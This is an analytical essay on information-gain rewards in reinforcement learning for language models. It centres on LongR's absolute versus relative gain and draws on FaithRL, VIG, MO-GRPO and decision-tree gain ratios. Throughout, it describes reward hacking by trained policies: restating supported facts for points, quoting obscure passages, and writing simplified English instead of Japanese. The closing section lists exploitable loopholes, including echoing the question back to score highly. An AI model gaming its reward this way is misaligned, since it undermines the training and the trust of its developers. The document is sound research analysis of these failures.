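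In *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026), a robot controller decides how many planned actions to carry out before it plans again, using a score that penalises long sequences. With the raw accumulated score, it chose only 5 or 10 actions. When the score was averaged per action, it favoured the extremes, 5 and 50. With the square root, it chose 15 most often and completed the most tasks.

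The clearest example involving rewards for text is in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, FaithRL, trains small models to reason about a supplied text. When an attempt reaches the right answer, a checking model gives each sentence of its reasoning +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not. The policy learned to collect points by restating supported facts. In one example, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier. The model named the two directors repeatedly and quoted their birth dates, but never compared the dates.

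Nie and colleagues responded with what they call an information gain penalty, though it measures how similar sentences are, not a change in log-probability. In the simple version, each supported sentence loses 0.2 points for every earlier sentence that closely resembles it. Ten sentences that all resemble one another form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190, so doubling their number roughly quadruples the penalty. A long chain of reasoning that keeps returning to the same people and dates can trigger the penalty even while making progress.

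The adopted version finds the earlier sentence most similar to each new one, called the anchor, and counts how often the chain has returned to that anchor. If each of the ten sentences is most similar to the one just before it, the counts add up to 9 instead of 45. If all of them are most similar to the first sentence, the total is still 45, so the penalty is not reduced for a chain that keeps returning to one statement. Another rule stops the penalty from pushing a supported sentence's reward below zero.

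Nie and colleagues computed both penalties on the same training outputs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The simple version gave the larger penalty for 71.14% of penalised outputs longer than 500 tokens, but for 20.54% of penalised outputs of all lengths. This confirms that the simple version's summed penalty weighs more heavily on long text. However, the percentages show only how often it was larger, not by how much, and a larger penalty may have been appropriate for some of the long outputs. The choice of version seems to have little effect on results. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, 80.84% of answers were faithful to the text with the anchor version and 79.96% with the simple one, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the penalty altogether lowered average faithfulness on five benchmarks from 79.77% to 77.88%.

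### What averaging costs

Averaging seems to prevent runaway length when the reward is an information gain. Yu and colleagues, who score quotations per token, found that when a model searched for one planted fact, its reasoning stayed about as long as under a reward for correct answers alone. Averaging does not prevent runaway length when the reward is a likelihood rather than a gain. Yoon and colleagues tested a bonus for average log-likelihood, and responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens because repetitive text is easy to predict, so adding it raises the average.

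Averaging penalises any token whose gain is below the average, including useful ones. In the landlord example, the phrase "due on 14 March" had an average gain of 1.73 nats. Cutting it to "14 March" would raise the average to 2.76 if the gains of the two remaining tokens stayed the same, but the reader would no longer know what happens on that date. The square-root score would also rise, though less sharply, from 3.45 to 3.90, and only the sum would fall.

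Averaging doesn't always favor fragments, because the verifier can't yet identify the passage at the start of a verbatim quotation, which reduces the total gain by a fixed amount. Suppose this reduction is 10 nats and the passage has a prior uncertainty of 2.5 nats per token. The average gain per token is then 1.5 nats for a 10-token quotation, 2.25 for 40 tokens and 2.45 for 200. Averaging therefore rewards a policy for extending a very short quotation, but adds almost no reward for extending one that is already long.

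Luo, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *VIG*, show a benefit and a drawback of averaging in models that reason about images. They reward the average amount by which seeing the image reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of its reasoning, alongside rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. On six benchmarks, adding the image reward shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 1,975 to 1,524 tokens and raised its accuracy from 62.9% to 64.9%. A reward for confidence with the image in view also shortened the reasoning, so the shortening doesn't depend on measuring gain. However, the confidence reward lowered accuracy on the five benchmarks where they compared the two rewards.

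So in this case shorter texts were mostly better, but Luo and colleagues suspect that the reward can reduce useful exploration on the hardest problems. They also note that a chain of reasoning that depends on one small visual detail can receive a lower reward than a chain with many mildly visual sentences.

Their deletion experiment shows that sentences that lower the average gain can still matter to the answer. They removed half the sentences from finished chains and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy was 80.75% without the highest-gain half and 72.36% without the lowest-gain half, although the low-gain sentences were somewhat longer, so removing them deleted more text. Many of the low-gain sentences were algebra, such as "Divide both sides by 2", which has a gain of only 0.01 because the image does little to help predict it, even though the calculation needs that step. In chains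 from a model trained without the gain reward, removing the low-gain half did less harm than removing the high-gain half. Training on the average had evidently removed much of the filler, leaving low-gain sentences that mattered. The average gave the policy no reason to keep those sentences, so that incentive had to come from the reward for correct answers.

These problems arise because the policy can change the length of the text being scored. *IG-Search* (2026) also averages over tokens, but it scores the reference answer, which the policy can't shorten.

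None of these rules corrects for obscurity. The irrelevant serial number and the relevant fact from the contract are both 20 tokens long, so any divisor based on length shrinks their rewards by the same factor.

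## Obscure text: the LongR experiment

LongR, which Yu and colleagues released in February 2026 and revised in October, is the clearest published case of researchers blaming an information-gain reward for a model quoting obscure text. They trained the same models with four different rewards and found that absolute gain led to lower accuracy than relative gain. They attributed the difference to the policy learning to quote wordy or obscure passages. The accuracy difference looks real and the explanation is plausible, but neither version of the paper measures the quotations.

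### How LongR scores a quotation

The policy receives a question and a long document in which nobody has marked the relevant passages in advance. Its instructions are to search for those passages, quote them word for word, and reason from the quotations to an answer. The policy puts the quotations in square brackets within its reasoning, so it can alternate between reading and reasoning.

A program extracts each bracketed passage and sends it to the verifier, a frozen copy of the open 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The verifier computes the passage's prior uncertainty, then its posterior uncertainty given the question and the document. Yu and colleagues chose a small verifier because it has to score every passage during training. A verifier eight times larger raised the final accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.6 points.

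The total reward is the sum of 1 point for the required format, 2 points for a correct answer, and the context reward. In the finished method, the context reward is the relative gain averaged over all distinct quotations in the output, or zero if there are none. Quoting the same passage twice therefore earns nothing extra, and quoting another passage raises the reward only if its relative gain is above the average of the others.

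Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 20,000 general instruction-following examples. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in two stages of 100 steps each, using documents of up to 16,000 tokens in the first stage and 32,000 in the second. The policy made 16 attempts at each question, each up to 4,096 tokens long.

LongR trained with *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO. DAPO computes advantages the same way, but it discards questions the policy always or never answers correctly. It also gives every token in a group equal weight, which avoids the length bias that may have affected the CTRL-RAG curves.

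### Four rewards compared

The main test was *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% on average. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7%. Yu and colleagues averaged four runs and gave a quarter of a point, the average score for a guess, to any answer their software could not parse.

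The outcome-only reward gives points for format and correctness. Two of the other rewards add absolute or relative gain to those points. The threshold reward adds 1 point to a quotation's score if its relative gain is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Short" documents have fewer than 32,000 words (180 questions), "medium" ones have 32,000 to 128,000 (215 questions), and "long" ones have more than 128,000 (108 questions).

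| Model | Reward | All questions | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Outcome only | 32.80 | 38.33 | 28.37 | 32.41 |
| 8B | Absolute gain | 32.41 | 35.97 | 33.14 | 25.00 |
| 8B | Threshold | 34.10 | 41.25 | 26.74 | 36.81 |
| 8B | Relative gain | 36.23 | 38.75 | 32.67 | 39.12 |
| 4B | Outcome only | 30.42 | 33.33 | 31.16 | 24.07 |
| 4B | Absolute gain | 31.61 | 36.67 | 31.63 | 23.15 |
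| 4B | Threshold | 33.95 | 40.14 | 29.77 | 31.94 |
| 4B | Relative gain | 35.44 | 38.75 | 37.21 | 26.39 |

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models scored 26.64% and 25.65%, barely better than guessing. The headline improvement of more than 9 points is measured from these scores. For the 8B model, the outcome-only reward accounts for about 6 of those points.

Yu and colleagues say that absolute gain underperforms because it is unbounded and sensitive to how complex a text is. They write that the policy tends to hack the reward by producing "unnecessarily verbose or esoteric segments" to maximise prior uncertainty, at the expense of relevance. This explanation combines four claims: the reward favours verbose text, it also favours esoteric text, the policy responded by quoting such text, and this is why accuracy was lower.

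### Verbose text and esoteric text

The claim about verbose text is weak because LongR's absolute gain is already a per-token average, which padding normally lowers, as it did in the supplier-contract example.

Averaging rewards a policy for extending a very short quotation, because the verifier can't determine from the first words which passage the policy is copying. But if the added text is as hard to predict as the rest, relative gain rises by exactly the same proportion as average gain. So this effect can't easily explain why one reward would produce verbose quotations and the other wouldn't.

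If anything, absolute gain might make quotations shorter, since a policy can raise the average by quoting only a name or date. DAPO also has an optional penalty for outputs that approach the maximum length, which would further discourage verbosity, but Yu and colleagues don't say whether they used it.

The claim about esoteric text is much stronger, because absolute gain grows with prior uncertainty. Training on it therefore rewards a policy for finding serial numbers, codes and rare names. Averaging over quotations doesn't prevent this, since the policy can maximise the average by quoting only the most obscure passage it can find.

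This establishes an incentive, but training doesn't always produce the behavior a reward favors. LongR's reinforcement learning lasted only 200 steps. The policy also had to produce obscure quotations by chance before training could reinforce them, and it started as an instruction-tuned model prompted for relevant passages.

Direct evidence would be quotations from the absolute-gain model that were longer, rarer or less relevant than those from the other models. Yu and colleagues report the length of the reasoning and the number of irrelevant citations when a model searches for one planted fact, but only for the relative-gain and outcome-only models. Those figures suggest that relative gain doesn't cause indiscriminate quoting, but they don't show the effect of absolute gain. For the ablation itself, Yu and colleagues report only accuracy.

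### How much worse was absolute gain?

Accuracy is the only evidence, so it matters which accuracy differences are reliable. The 8B model trained on absolute gain scored 0.39 points lower than the outcome-only 8B model (about two questions out of 503), while the 4B model trained on absolute gain scored 1.19 points higher than its outcome-only counterpart (about six questions). If the policy had hacked the absolute-gain reward badly enough to damage its answers, the models trained on it should have scored lower than the outcome-only models, and these results don't consistently show that.

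The 8B comparison also has a confounder, because the outcome-only model's prompt didn't include an instruction to give quotations, while the other models' prompts did. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the outcome-only model used the same prompt as LongR. It scored 31.81% against LongR's 36.23%, which is good evidence that LongR's advantage doesn't come from the prompt. The control is also a fairer baseline for absolute gain, which scored 32.41%. With the prompt held constant, adding absolute gain therefore gave a slightly higher score at 8B as well, by 0.60 points.

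Both differences are smaller than the noise from sampling the answers. When Yu and colleagues evaluated one trained LongR model with different decoding seeds, its score ranged from 35.79% to 37.77%. These scores correspond to 180 and 190 correct answers out of 503, so each is probably from a single pass through the benchmark. Averaging over four passes would shrink the range by about half, to roughly 1 point, which is still more than twice the 0.39-point gap.

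Training adds noise as well as decoding, since the researchers would get a different model if they repeated the training run with a different seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the training seed, with fixed data, a fixed recipe and no randomness in decoding. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

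In the reinforcement learning experiments in *What Broke & Why* (2026), scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. With that much variation, a convincing comparison needs 16 runs of each method for a 5-point difference and about 99 for a 2-point difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

LongR's training seems to be less noisy than that. After the main run, Yu and colleagues trained four more 8B models on relative gain, one with a smaller verifier, one with a larger verifier and two with other reinforcement learning algorithms. The five scores range from 34.59% to 36.83%, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, even though the settings were deliberately different. The scores of the five equivalent 4B models range from 33.90% to 36.08%. Even with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, it would take more than 80 runs of each method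 to establish a 0.39-point difference.

These extra runs do support another of LongR's claims, that relative gain works better than absolute gain. All ten relative-gain models beat the absolute-gain model of the same size, and in the main comparison the gap is 3.8 points at both sizes. There was only one absolute-gain run at each size, and either could have been unlucky, but it would be surprising if both were. The threshold reward also beat absolute gain at both sizes, by 1.7 and 2.3 points.

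Relative gain leads by about 19 questions with both models, but the lead comes from documents of different lengths. For the 8B model, about 15 of those questions concern long documents, and absolute gain is slightly ahead on medium ones. For the 4B model, 12 concern medium documents and fewer than 4 concern long ones. Anyone who argues that absolute gain teaches a particular bad habit would have to explain why the habit hurts the two models at such different lengths.

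The 8B absolute-gain model scored exactly 25.00% on long documents, the same as guessing. It may have been guessing, or it may have failed to produce readable answers, since the quarter-point rule would also give 25% to a model that never produced one. The number of unreadable answers would help show whether the model finished its reasoning and chose badly or ran out of room.

### When the context reward drowns out the answer

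Absolute gain could have lowered accuracy even if the policy never quoted obscure text, because the gain from quoting ordinary text may be large compared with the 2 points for a correct answer. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports perplexities of 14.26 on a set of Wikipedia articles and 17.39 on web text for a compressed version of Qwen3-4B, the model LongR uses as its verifier. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so these correspond to 2.66 and 2.86 nats per token. If the document removed 90% of that uncertainty, a quotation from ordinary text would have an absolute gain of about 2.5.

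DAPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a large reward does harm only if some attempts receive more of it than others. Suppose one attempt at the supplier-contract question quotes the relevant fact and answers correctly, while another quotes the irrelevant serial number and answers wrongly. With absolute gain, the correct attempt earns 1 + 2 + 2.25 = 5.25 points and the wrong one earns 1 + 0 + 4.60 = 5.60, so training favours the wrong answer. With relative gain, the correct attempt earns 3.90 points and the wrong one earns 1.92.

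Relative gain is at most 1, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one in the same format only if the correct attempt's relative gain is below −1. That would require the question and document to more than double the verifier's uncertainty about the quotation. The context reward therefore almost never puts a wrong answer ahead of a correct one, whether or not relative gain picks out better quotations.

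Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how several rewards share influence when they are added together and then normalised as a group. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group, the correlation between one reward and the final advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If a quarter of the attempts are correct, LongR's answer reward has a standard deviation of 0.87. Suppose that the absolute gain varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 nats and the relative gain with one of 0.15. Then:

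| Context reward | Correlation of answer reward with advantage | Correlation of context reward with advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Relative gain | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The two spreads are invented because Yu and colleagues don't report them, but the difference in scale is realistic. With absolute gain, training would depend more on which passage the policy quoted than on whether it answered correctly.

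This can happen even if the policy doesn't seek out obscure passages. Two attempts might both answer correctly, one using a clause written in common words and the other using a table of dates. The second gets a higher reward for reasons unrelated to the quality of its reasoning, which adds noise to the training signal. The policy might also raise its absolute gain by copying more accurately, which is harmless, but learn less about how to answer.

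Ichihara and colleagues observed a reward with a large spread dominating training. They trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more between translations. Ordinary GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simplified English instead of Japanese. A judge model rated its translations above the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, readability rose only to 0.69, accuracy rose to 0.66, and the judge rated the trained model's translations higher 68.8% of the time.

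Ichihara and colleagues call this reward hacking, so hacking and drowning out the answer are not sharply distinct. If the policy starts to quote obscure text, a dominant context reward will reinforce those quotations more strongly. The two explanations still differ on whether the quotations actually became more obscure, which is the point LongR makes.

Group normalisation can also make a very small reward dominant. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks and added a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus supplies most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that variation up to its usual size, so making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help. The agents predicted their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Removing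 only the division by the standard deviation brought them back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

LongR should be less exposed to this problem, because DAPO discards groups in which every answer is wrong. If Yu and colleagues kept that filter, each group of 16 attempts had at least one correct answer and one wrong answer, so the standard deviation of the answer reward was between 0.48 and 1. A relative gain between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so it could rarely dominate the answer reward, but an absolute gain with a standard deviation above 1 nat always would. Wang found that skipping the failed groups only partly solved the problem in the household tasks, where performance stayed about 10 points below the baseline.

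Changing the divisor alone wouldn't solve LongR's version of the problem. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one supplies 91% of the variance that sets the divisor. Its method replaces the divisor with one that ignores differences in scale, but leaves the summed reward being divided unchanged. In the contract example, the wrong attempt would still score higher than the correct one, with 5.60 points to 5.25.

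### Measurements that would settle it

The easiest test needs no new training method. The verifier already computes prior and posterior uncertainty for every quotation to calculate the reward, so researchers would only have to save these numbers and each quotation's length. They could then plot how these values change over the 200 steps and compare the four models on the same questions.

Prior uncertainty would need a baseline, because a document full of part numbers contains more obscure text than a novel does. A sensible baseline is the average prior uncertainty of random passages of the same length from the same document. Prior uncertainty would also rise if a policy learned to quote good evidence, which often consists of names and dates. Someone would therefore have to judge whether each quotation is relevant, ideally without knowing which model produced it.

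If the policy hacked the reward as Yu and colleagues describe, its quotations should become more obscure than the baseline and less relevant as training goes on, and this should happen much more with absolute gain than with relative gain. Shorter quotations with higher prior uncertainty would suggest that the policy is quoting bare names and numbers. If obscurity and relevance stay about the same in both models, the lower accuracy must have another cause, probably the large context reward.

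A second experiment could separate the size of the reward from its preference for obscure text. LongR compares a large reward that favours obscurity with a small one that doesn't, so two things change at once. Two further models would fill in the missing combinations:

| | Small spread within a group | Large spread within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | Missing: multiply by a constant below 1 | LongR's ablation, 32.41% |
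| Relative gain | LongR, 36.23% | Missing: multiply by a constant above 1 |

The enlarged relative gain is the more informative of the two because it would carry as much weight against the answer reward as absolute gain does, without adding extra reward for obscure text. If accuracy with it fell to around 32%, the size of the reward would be enough to explain LongR's result. If accuracy stayed near 36%, the preference for obscure text would be the likelier cause.

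If the reduced absolute gain does well, the result is harder to interpret, because shrinking the reward also weakens the incentive to hack it. But the result would still be useful in practice, because it would mean that multiplying by a constant works about as well as dividing by prior uncertainty. If the reduced gain does badly even at a small scale, that would be evidence against the drowning-out explanation.

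A fixed constant is better for this purpose than normalising each reward separately within its group, as Ichihara and colleagues do. When all the quotations in a group have nearly the same gain, normalising the gain separately would magnify trivial differences until they mattered as much as a correct answer.

Each combination would need several training runs. The existing LongR models suggest that the standard deviation between runs is about 0.9 points. If so, four runs of each combination would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points, by the formula in *What Broke & Why*.

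## Dividing by prior uncertainty

Relative gain corrects for obscurity, which a divisor based on length can't do, by dividing the absolute gain by the text's own prior uncertainty:

relative gain = [L(s) − L(s|c)]/L(s) = 1 − L(s|c)/L(s)

A relative gain of 0.9 means that the context removed 90% of the verifier's uncertainty, whether that uncertainty started at 1 nat per token or 10. Length cancels out because both averages divide by the same number of tokens. Yu and colleagues chose this measure for LongR because it doesn't depend on the scale of the raw gain.

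### A ceiling but no floor

A negative log-probability can't fall below zero, so L(s|c)/L(s) can't either when L(s) is above zero. Relative gain is therefore at most 1, and it reaches 1 when the context makes every token certain. It is 0 when the context doesn't help.

L(s|c) has no upper bound, so relative gain has no lower bound. A context that triples the verifier's uncertainty gives a relative gain of −2, and one that multiplies it by ten gives −9. The same increase in uncertainty lowers relative gain more when the text was more predictable to begin with. Adding 1 nat per token gives −0.2 if the text started at 5 nats per token, but −10 if it started at 0.1.

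The ceiling limits how much obscurity can earn, but some preference for obscure text remains. Division would cancel obscurity completely only if the uncertainty left over rose in proportion to the uncertainty at the start. For a verbatim quotation, much of what is left over is the roughly fixed cost of locating the passage. Suppose this cost is always 10 nats and the copying is otherwise perfect:

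| Quotation | Surprisal in nats | Total gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens at 2.5 nats | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 20 tokens at 5.0 nats | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 100 tokens at 1.5 nats | 150 | 140 | 0.93 |
| 200 tokens at 2.5 nats | 500 | 490 | 0.98 |

Both measures rank the four quotations in order of surprisal. The last quotation has about twelve times the total gain of the first, but its relative gain is only 0.18 higher.

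Padding can still raise relative gain slightly, too. An added token does this if the context removes a larger share of its uncertainty than of the uncertainty in the text so far. For example, the context might reduce a boilerplate token's uncertainty by 96%, from 1.25 nats to 0.05. Adding that token to the first quotation in the table raises the relative gain from 0.800 to 0.804. It lowers the absolute gain from 2.00 to 1.96 nats per token, because the boilerplate was already easy to predict without the context. Absolute gain therefore gives the better incentive on this kind of padding, but relative gain can rise by at most another 0.2, whereas LongR gives 2 points for a correct answer.

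### Older versions of the same idea

Statisticians, computer scientists and linguists have all divided an information measure by some kind of uncertainty, for much the same reason.

| Measure | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | 1 − L(s\|c)/L(s) | Up to 1, with no lower bound |
| Theil's uncertainty coefficient | [H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)]/H(Y) | 0 to 1 |
| Quinlan's gain ratio | gain(A)/IV(A) | 0 to 1 |
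| Normalised pointwise mutual information | log [p(x, y)/(p(x) × p(y))]/[−log p(x, y)] | −1 to 1 |

Yu and colleagues take the idea of relative information gain from a 1967 book by the economist Henri Theil. Signorell, in *Uncertainty Coefficient*, a manual page for statistical software, describes Theil's coefficient as the proportion of the uncertainty in one variable that another explains. It equals the mutual information of the two variables divided by the entropy of the variable being explained.

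Theil's coefficient can't be negative because it averages over all cases before it divides. LongR divides for each quotation and averages afterwards, which can give a very different number. Suppose again that the rent is due on 14 March nine times in ten and on 3 April one time in ten, but some of the landlord's letters are smudged. A clear letter always means March, and a smudged one leaves the two dates equally likely.

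| Case | Frequency | Uncertainty without the letter | Uncertainty with the letter | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, clear letter | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0 | 1.00 |
| March, smudged letter | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.693 | −5.58 |
| April, smudged letter | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.693 | 0.70 |

The letters reduce the average uncertainty from 0.325 nats to 0.139, so Theil's coefficient is 0.57. The frequency-weighted average of the three relative gains is 0.31. The large negative value in the second row comes from dividing by a small number, not from a bad verifier, since every probability here is correct.

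Dividing by entropy also doesn't remove the score that chance alone would produce. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, studied a close relative of Theil's coefficient that divides mutual information by the square root of the product of the two entropies. People use this measure to judge how well a program has sorted data into groups. Vinh and colleagues sorted data points into groups at random, 10,000 times for each number of groups, and compared the results with a "true" grouping. The average score rose with the number of groups, especially when there were few data points per group, so a random sorting into seven groups would tend to beat one into three.

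Their correction subtracts the score expected by chance and divides by the largest possible improvement over chance: (score − expected)/(maximum − expected). Relative gain has a similar problem, because a passage copied at random from the document also earns a reward. If the maximum were 1, random passages averaged 0.60, and the relevant passage scored 0.86, the corrected scores would be 0 and 0.65.

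#### The gain ratio

The closest parallel to the problem of obscure quotations comes from decision trees, which classify an object by checking one attribute after another. An early method of building them picked the attribute with the highest information gain about the object's class. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, points out that an attribute with a different random value for every object would get the maximum gain, though it would be useless for classifying new objects. A serial number is such an attribute. Less extreme cases had already come up in practice. In one medical task, the method chose the patient's age, split into nine ranges, though specialists judged it less relevant than other attributes.

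Quinlan's gain ratio divides the gain from an attribute A by IV(A), the information one gets by learning A's value. The algorithm chooses an attribute much as the policy chooses a quotation, and in both cases the divisor measures uncertainty about what is chosen. In an example with 14 objects, the attribute "outlook" has a gain of 0.246 bits and "humidity" has a gain of 0.151 bits. Outlook has three values and an IV of 1.58 bits, while humidity has two equally common values and an IV of 1 bit. Their gain ratios are therefore 0.156 and 0.151, so the division removes nearly all of outlook's lead.

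But using the gain ratio doesn't always rule out the serial number. Those 14 objects split nine to five between two classes, so a unique number for each object would have a gain of 0.940 bits, an IV of 3.81 bits and a gain ratio of 0.247, well above that of outlook. White and Liu (1994), in *Bias in Information-Based Measures in Decision Tree Induction*, found in simulations that information gain, the gain ratio and a third, then-recent measure all favoured attributes with many values. They recommend measures that use the chi-square distribution, which automatically allow for the number of values.

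Dividing also creates an opposite bias. Quinlan warns that the ratio may favour attributes with a very small IV, and that it is undefined when IV is zero. Suppose 1,000 objects split evenly into two classes, and an attribute has the same value for all but one of them. Its gain is about 0.001 bits and its IV is 0.0114 bits, so its ratio is 0.088. Another attribute that divides the objects into equal halves has an IV of 1 bit, so a gain of 0.08 bits gives it a ratio of 0.08. The ratio therefore ranks the nearly useless first attribute higher, although its gain is 80 times smaller.

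Quinlan's safeguard is to consider only attributes whose gain is at least average, then pick the one with the highest ratio. It worked well when every attribute had two values. On one task with 551 objects, the gain ratio produced a tree of 143 nodes, while the smallest tree known before had 175. A similar rule for quotations would reward relative gain only when the absolute gain passed some minimum. That would exclude trivial sentences, but obscure ones would easily pass the minimum.

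#### Normalised pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information favours rare word pairs. A normalised version, which Williams attributes to Bouma (2009), divides the score by −log p(x, y), the surprisal of seeing both words together. The result is +1 when two words occur only together, 0 when they are independent, and −1 when they occur separately but never together.

The fixed range makes scores easier to read, but Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, found that it barely changed the ranking. They ranked 70,922 word pairs from the French Wikipedia by raw and normalised score, and the two sets of ranks roughly matched. For example, "basidiomycota" (a division of fungi) and "champignon" had a raw score of 13.66 bits, against 10.61 for "chanson" and "single", a pair about nine times as common. After normalisation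 the scores were 0.92 and 0.91, so the rarer pair still ranked higher.

A stronger correction can favor general words too much. Role and Nadif also tried cubing the joint probability inside the logarithm, which changed the words most strongly associated with "football" from "midfielder" and "cornerbacks" to "league", "clubs" and "england". This is an improvement only if one wants general words rather than specific ones.

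Dividing by joint surprisal would have almost no effect on how quotations compare, because nearly all the joint surprisal of a quotation and a long contract comes from the contract, say 50,000 nats. Dividing the total gains of the relevant fact, the padded version and the serial number by about 50,000 gives 0.0009, 0.0027 and 0.0018, in the same order as before. The divisor has to depend on the quotation alone. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) lists several normalisations for comparing how strongly common and rare image labels are associated with gender, including one of this kind, which uses the probability of only one of the two items. It notes that each normalisation affects the measure differently.

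### LongR's tests of the reward

Yu and colleagues ran several small tests in which the verifier scored prepared sentences. They built one example from RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks on long documents. In that example, a common-sense sentence had a relative gain of 0.38, compared with 0.91 for a target sentence containing a random identifier. The common-sense sentence was easy to predict without the document, so the document had less to add.

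They describe relative gain as a filter that drives the reward for irrelevant or commonly known text to near zero, but 0.38 is not near zero. The example also doesn't show that dividing helps. The target had higher prior uncertainty and higher relative gain, so its absolute gain, the product of the two, must also have been higher. A reward that simply favoured obscure text would have given the same ranking.

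The query-switching test is better evidence of sensitivity to relevance. Changing only the question reversed the ranking of two facts with random identifiers, and rarity can't explain that reversal. The ranking was correct in 100% of examples, including after Yu and colleagues swapped the positions of the facts in the document.

The question probably helps the verifier because it shares words with the sentence that answers it and suggests which passage the quotation will come from. Both effects should be weaker when the answer depends on a passage worded quite differently from the question.

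This result supports giving the verifier the question, but it provides little evidence for or against dividing by prior uncertainty. L(s) doesn't depend on the question. The identifiers also have a uniform format, which should make L(s) similar for the two facts. When two quotations have equal prior uncertainty, absolute and relative gain rank them the same way.

In a third test, Yu and colleagues inserted three irrelevant sentences at random places in each document: one with a rare personal name, one with a numerical record, and one with a fact specific to the document. The relevant evidence outscored all three in every example.

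| Irrelevant sentence | Mean lead of the relevant evidence | Highest possible mean score of the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rare person's name | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Numerical record | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Document-specific fact | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The last column follows from the ceiling of 1. If the evidence scored about 0.86, as it did in the test of evidence position, the irrelevant sentences averaged about 0.61, 0.54 and 0.46. Dividing by prior uncertainty could have made a difference here, since the sentences presumably varied in prior uncertainty. But Yu and colleagues don't report absolute gains for them, so we can't tell whether absolute gain would have done worse at ranking them.

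#### From ranking sentences to training a policy

Although irrelevant quotations can earn positive rewards, Yu and colleagues argue that the useful signal is how much more relevant quotations earn. That is reasonable for LongR's training method, which uses only differences between attempts at the same question. But there is such a difference only if at least one attempt quotes the relevant evidence. A policy can answer correctly by guessing or from memory, so a group of attempts may contain correct answers but no relevant quotations. Training would then favour the attempt that copied a rare name (reward 0.61) over the one that copied another fact (0.46), and either of them over an attempt with no quotations (0).

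A trained policy can also choose from far more passages than the three in the test. Suppose the relative gains of 1,000 irrelevant passages in a document follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure). The highest gain should then be about 0.93, which is more than the 0.86 for the relevant evidence. The policy doesn't search every passage, but training rewards any habit that leads it to high-scoring ones. So even if the relevant evidence always outscores three arbitrary sentences, the highest-scoring passage in a document can still be irrelevant.

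Yu and colleagues examined a trained policy's own output on needle-in-a-haystack tasks, which plant one fact in a text. The LongR model's reasoning was about as long as the outcome-only model's overall, and slightly shorter for texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The two 8-billion-parameter models also cited nearly the same number of irrelevant passages at every text length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

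These results are evidence that the policy doesn't copy indiscriminately, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't favor obscure text. The planted fact is often the most obscure thing in the document, such as a random number in ordinary prose, so a policy that had learned to look for obscure text would find it and pass the test. Such a policy would find it harder to pass if the document contained many irrelevant codes and one relevant sentence in plain English.

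### Loopholes in the formula

The supplier contract shows how relative gain treats quotations that nobody would want to reward. The uncertainties below are invented and given in nats per token.

| Quotation | Prior uncertainty | Posterior uncertainty | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Copied serial number | 5.0 | 0.40 | 4.60 | 0.92 |
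| Invented serial number | 5.0 | 5.20 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| User's question, echoed back | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 0.97 |
| Near-certain sentence, document helps | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.90 |
| Near-certain sentence, document misleads | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −1.00 |

The copied serial number no longer earns twice as much reward as the relevant fact, but it still earns slightly more. If the question helps as much as it did in LongR's tests, the relevant fact should earn more.

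An invented serial number earns no reward, like any other gibberish, but a small mistake in a real one reduces the reward only slightly. If the policy copies the 20-token serial number with one wrong digit, and the error adds 10 nats to the remaining uncertainty, that uncertainty rises from 8 to 18 nats, out of about 100. The relative gain falls only from 0.92 to 0.82, even though the quotation is now false.

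Quoting the question earns a higher reward than any other quotation in the table, and the policy can do it without reading the document. This works because LongR gives the verifier the question when computing posterior uncertainty but not prior uncertainty, so text that was hard to predict becomes trivial to copy. LongR averages over quotations, so the policy would earn the most by quoting only the question. Yu and colleagues don't report a model doing this, but they also don't describe checking that bracketed passages appear in the document. A simple text search would catch echoed questions, invented numbers and wrong digits.

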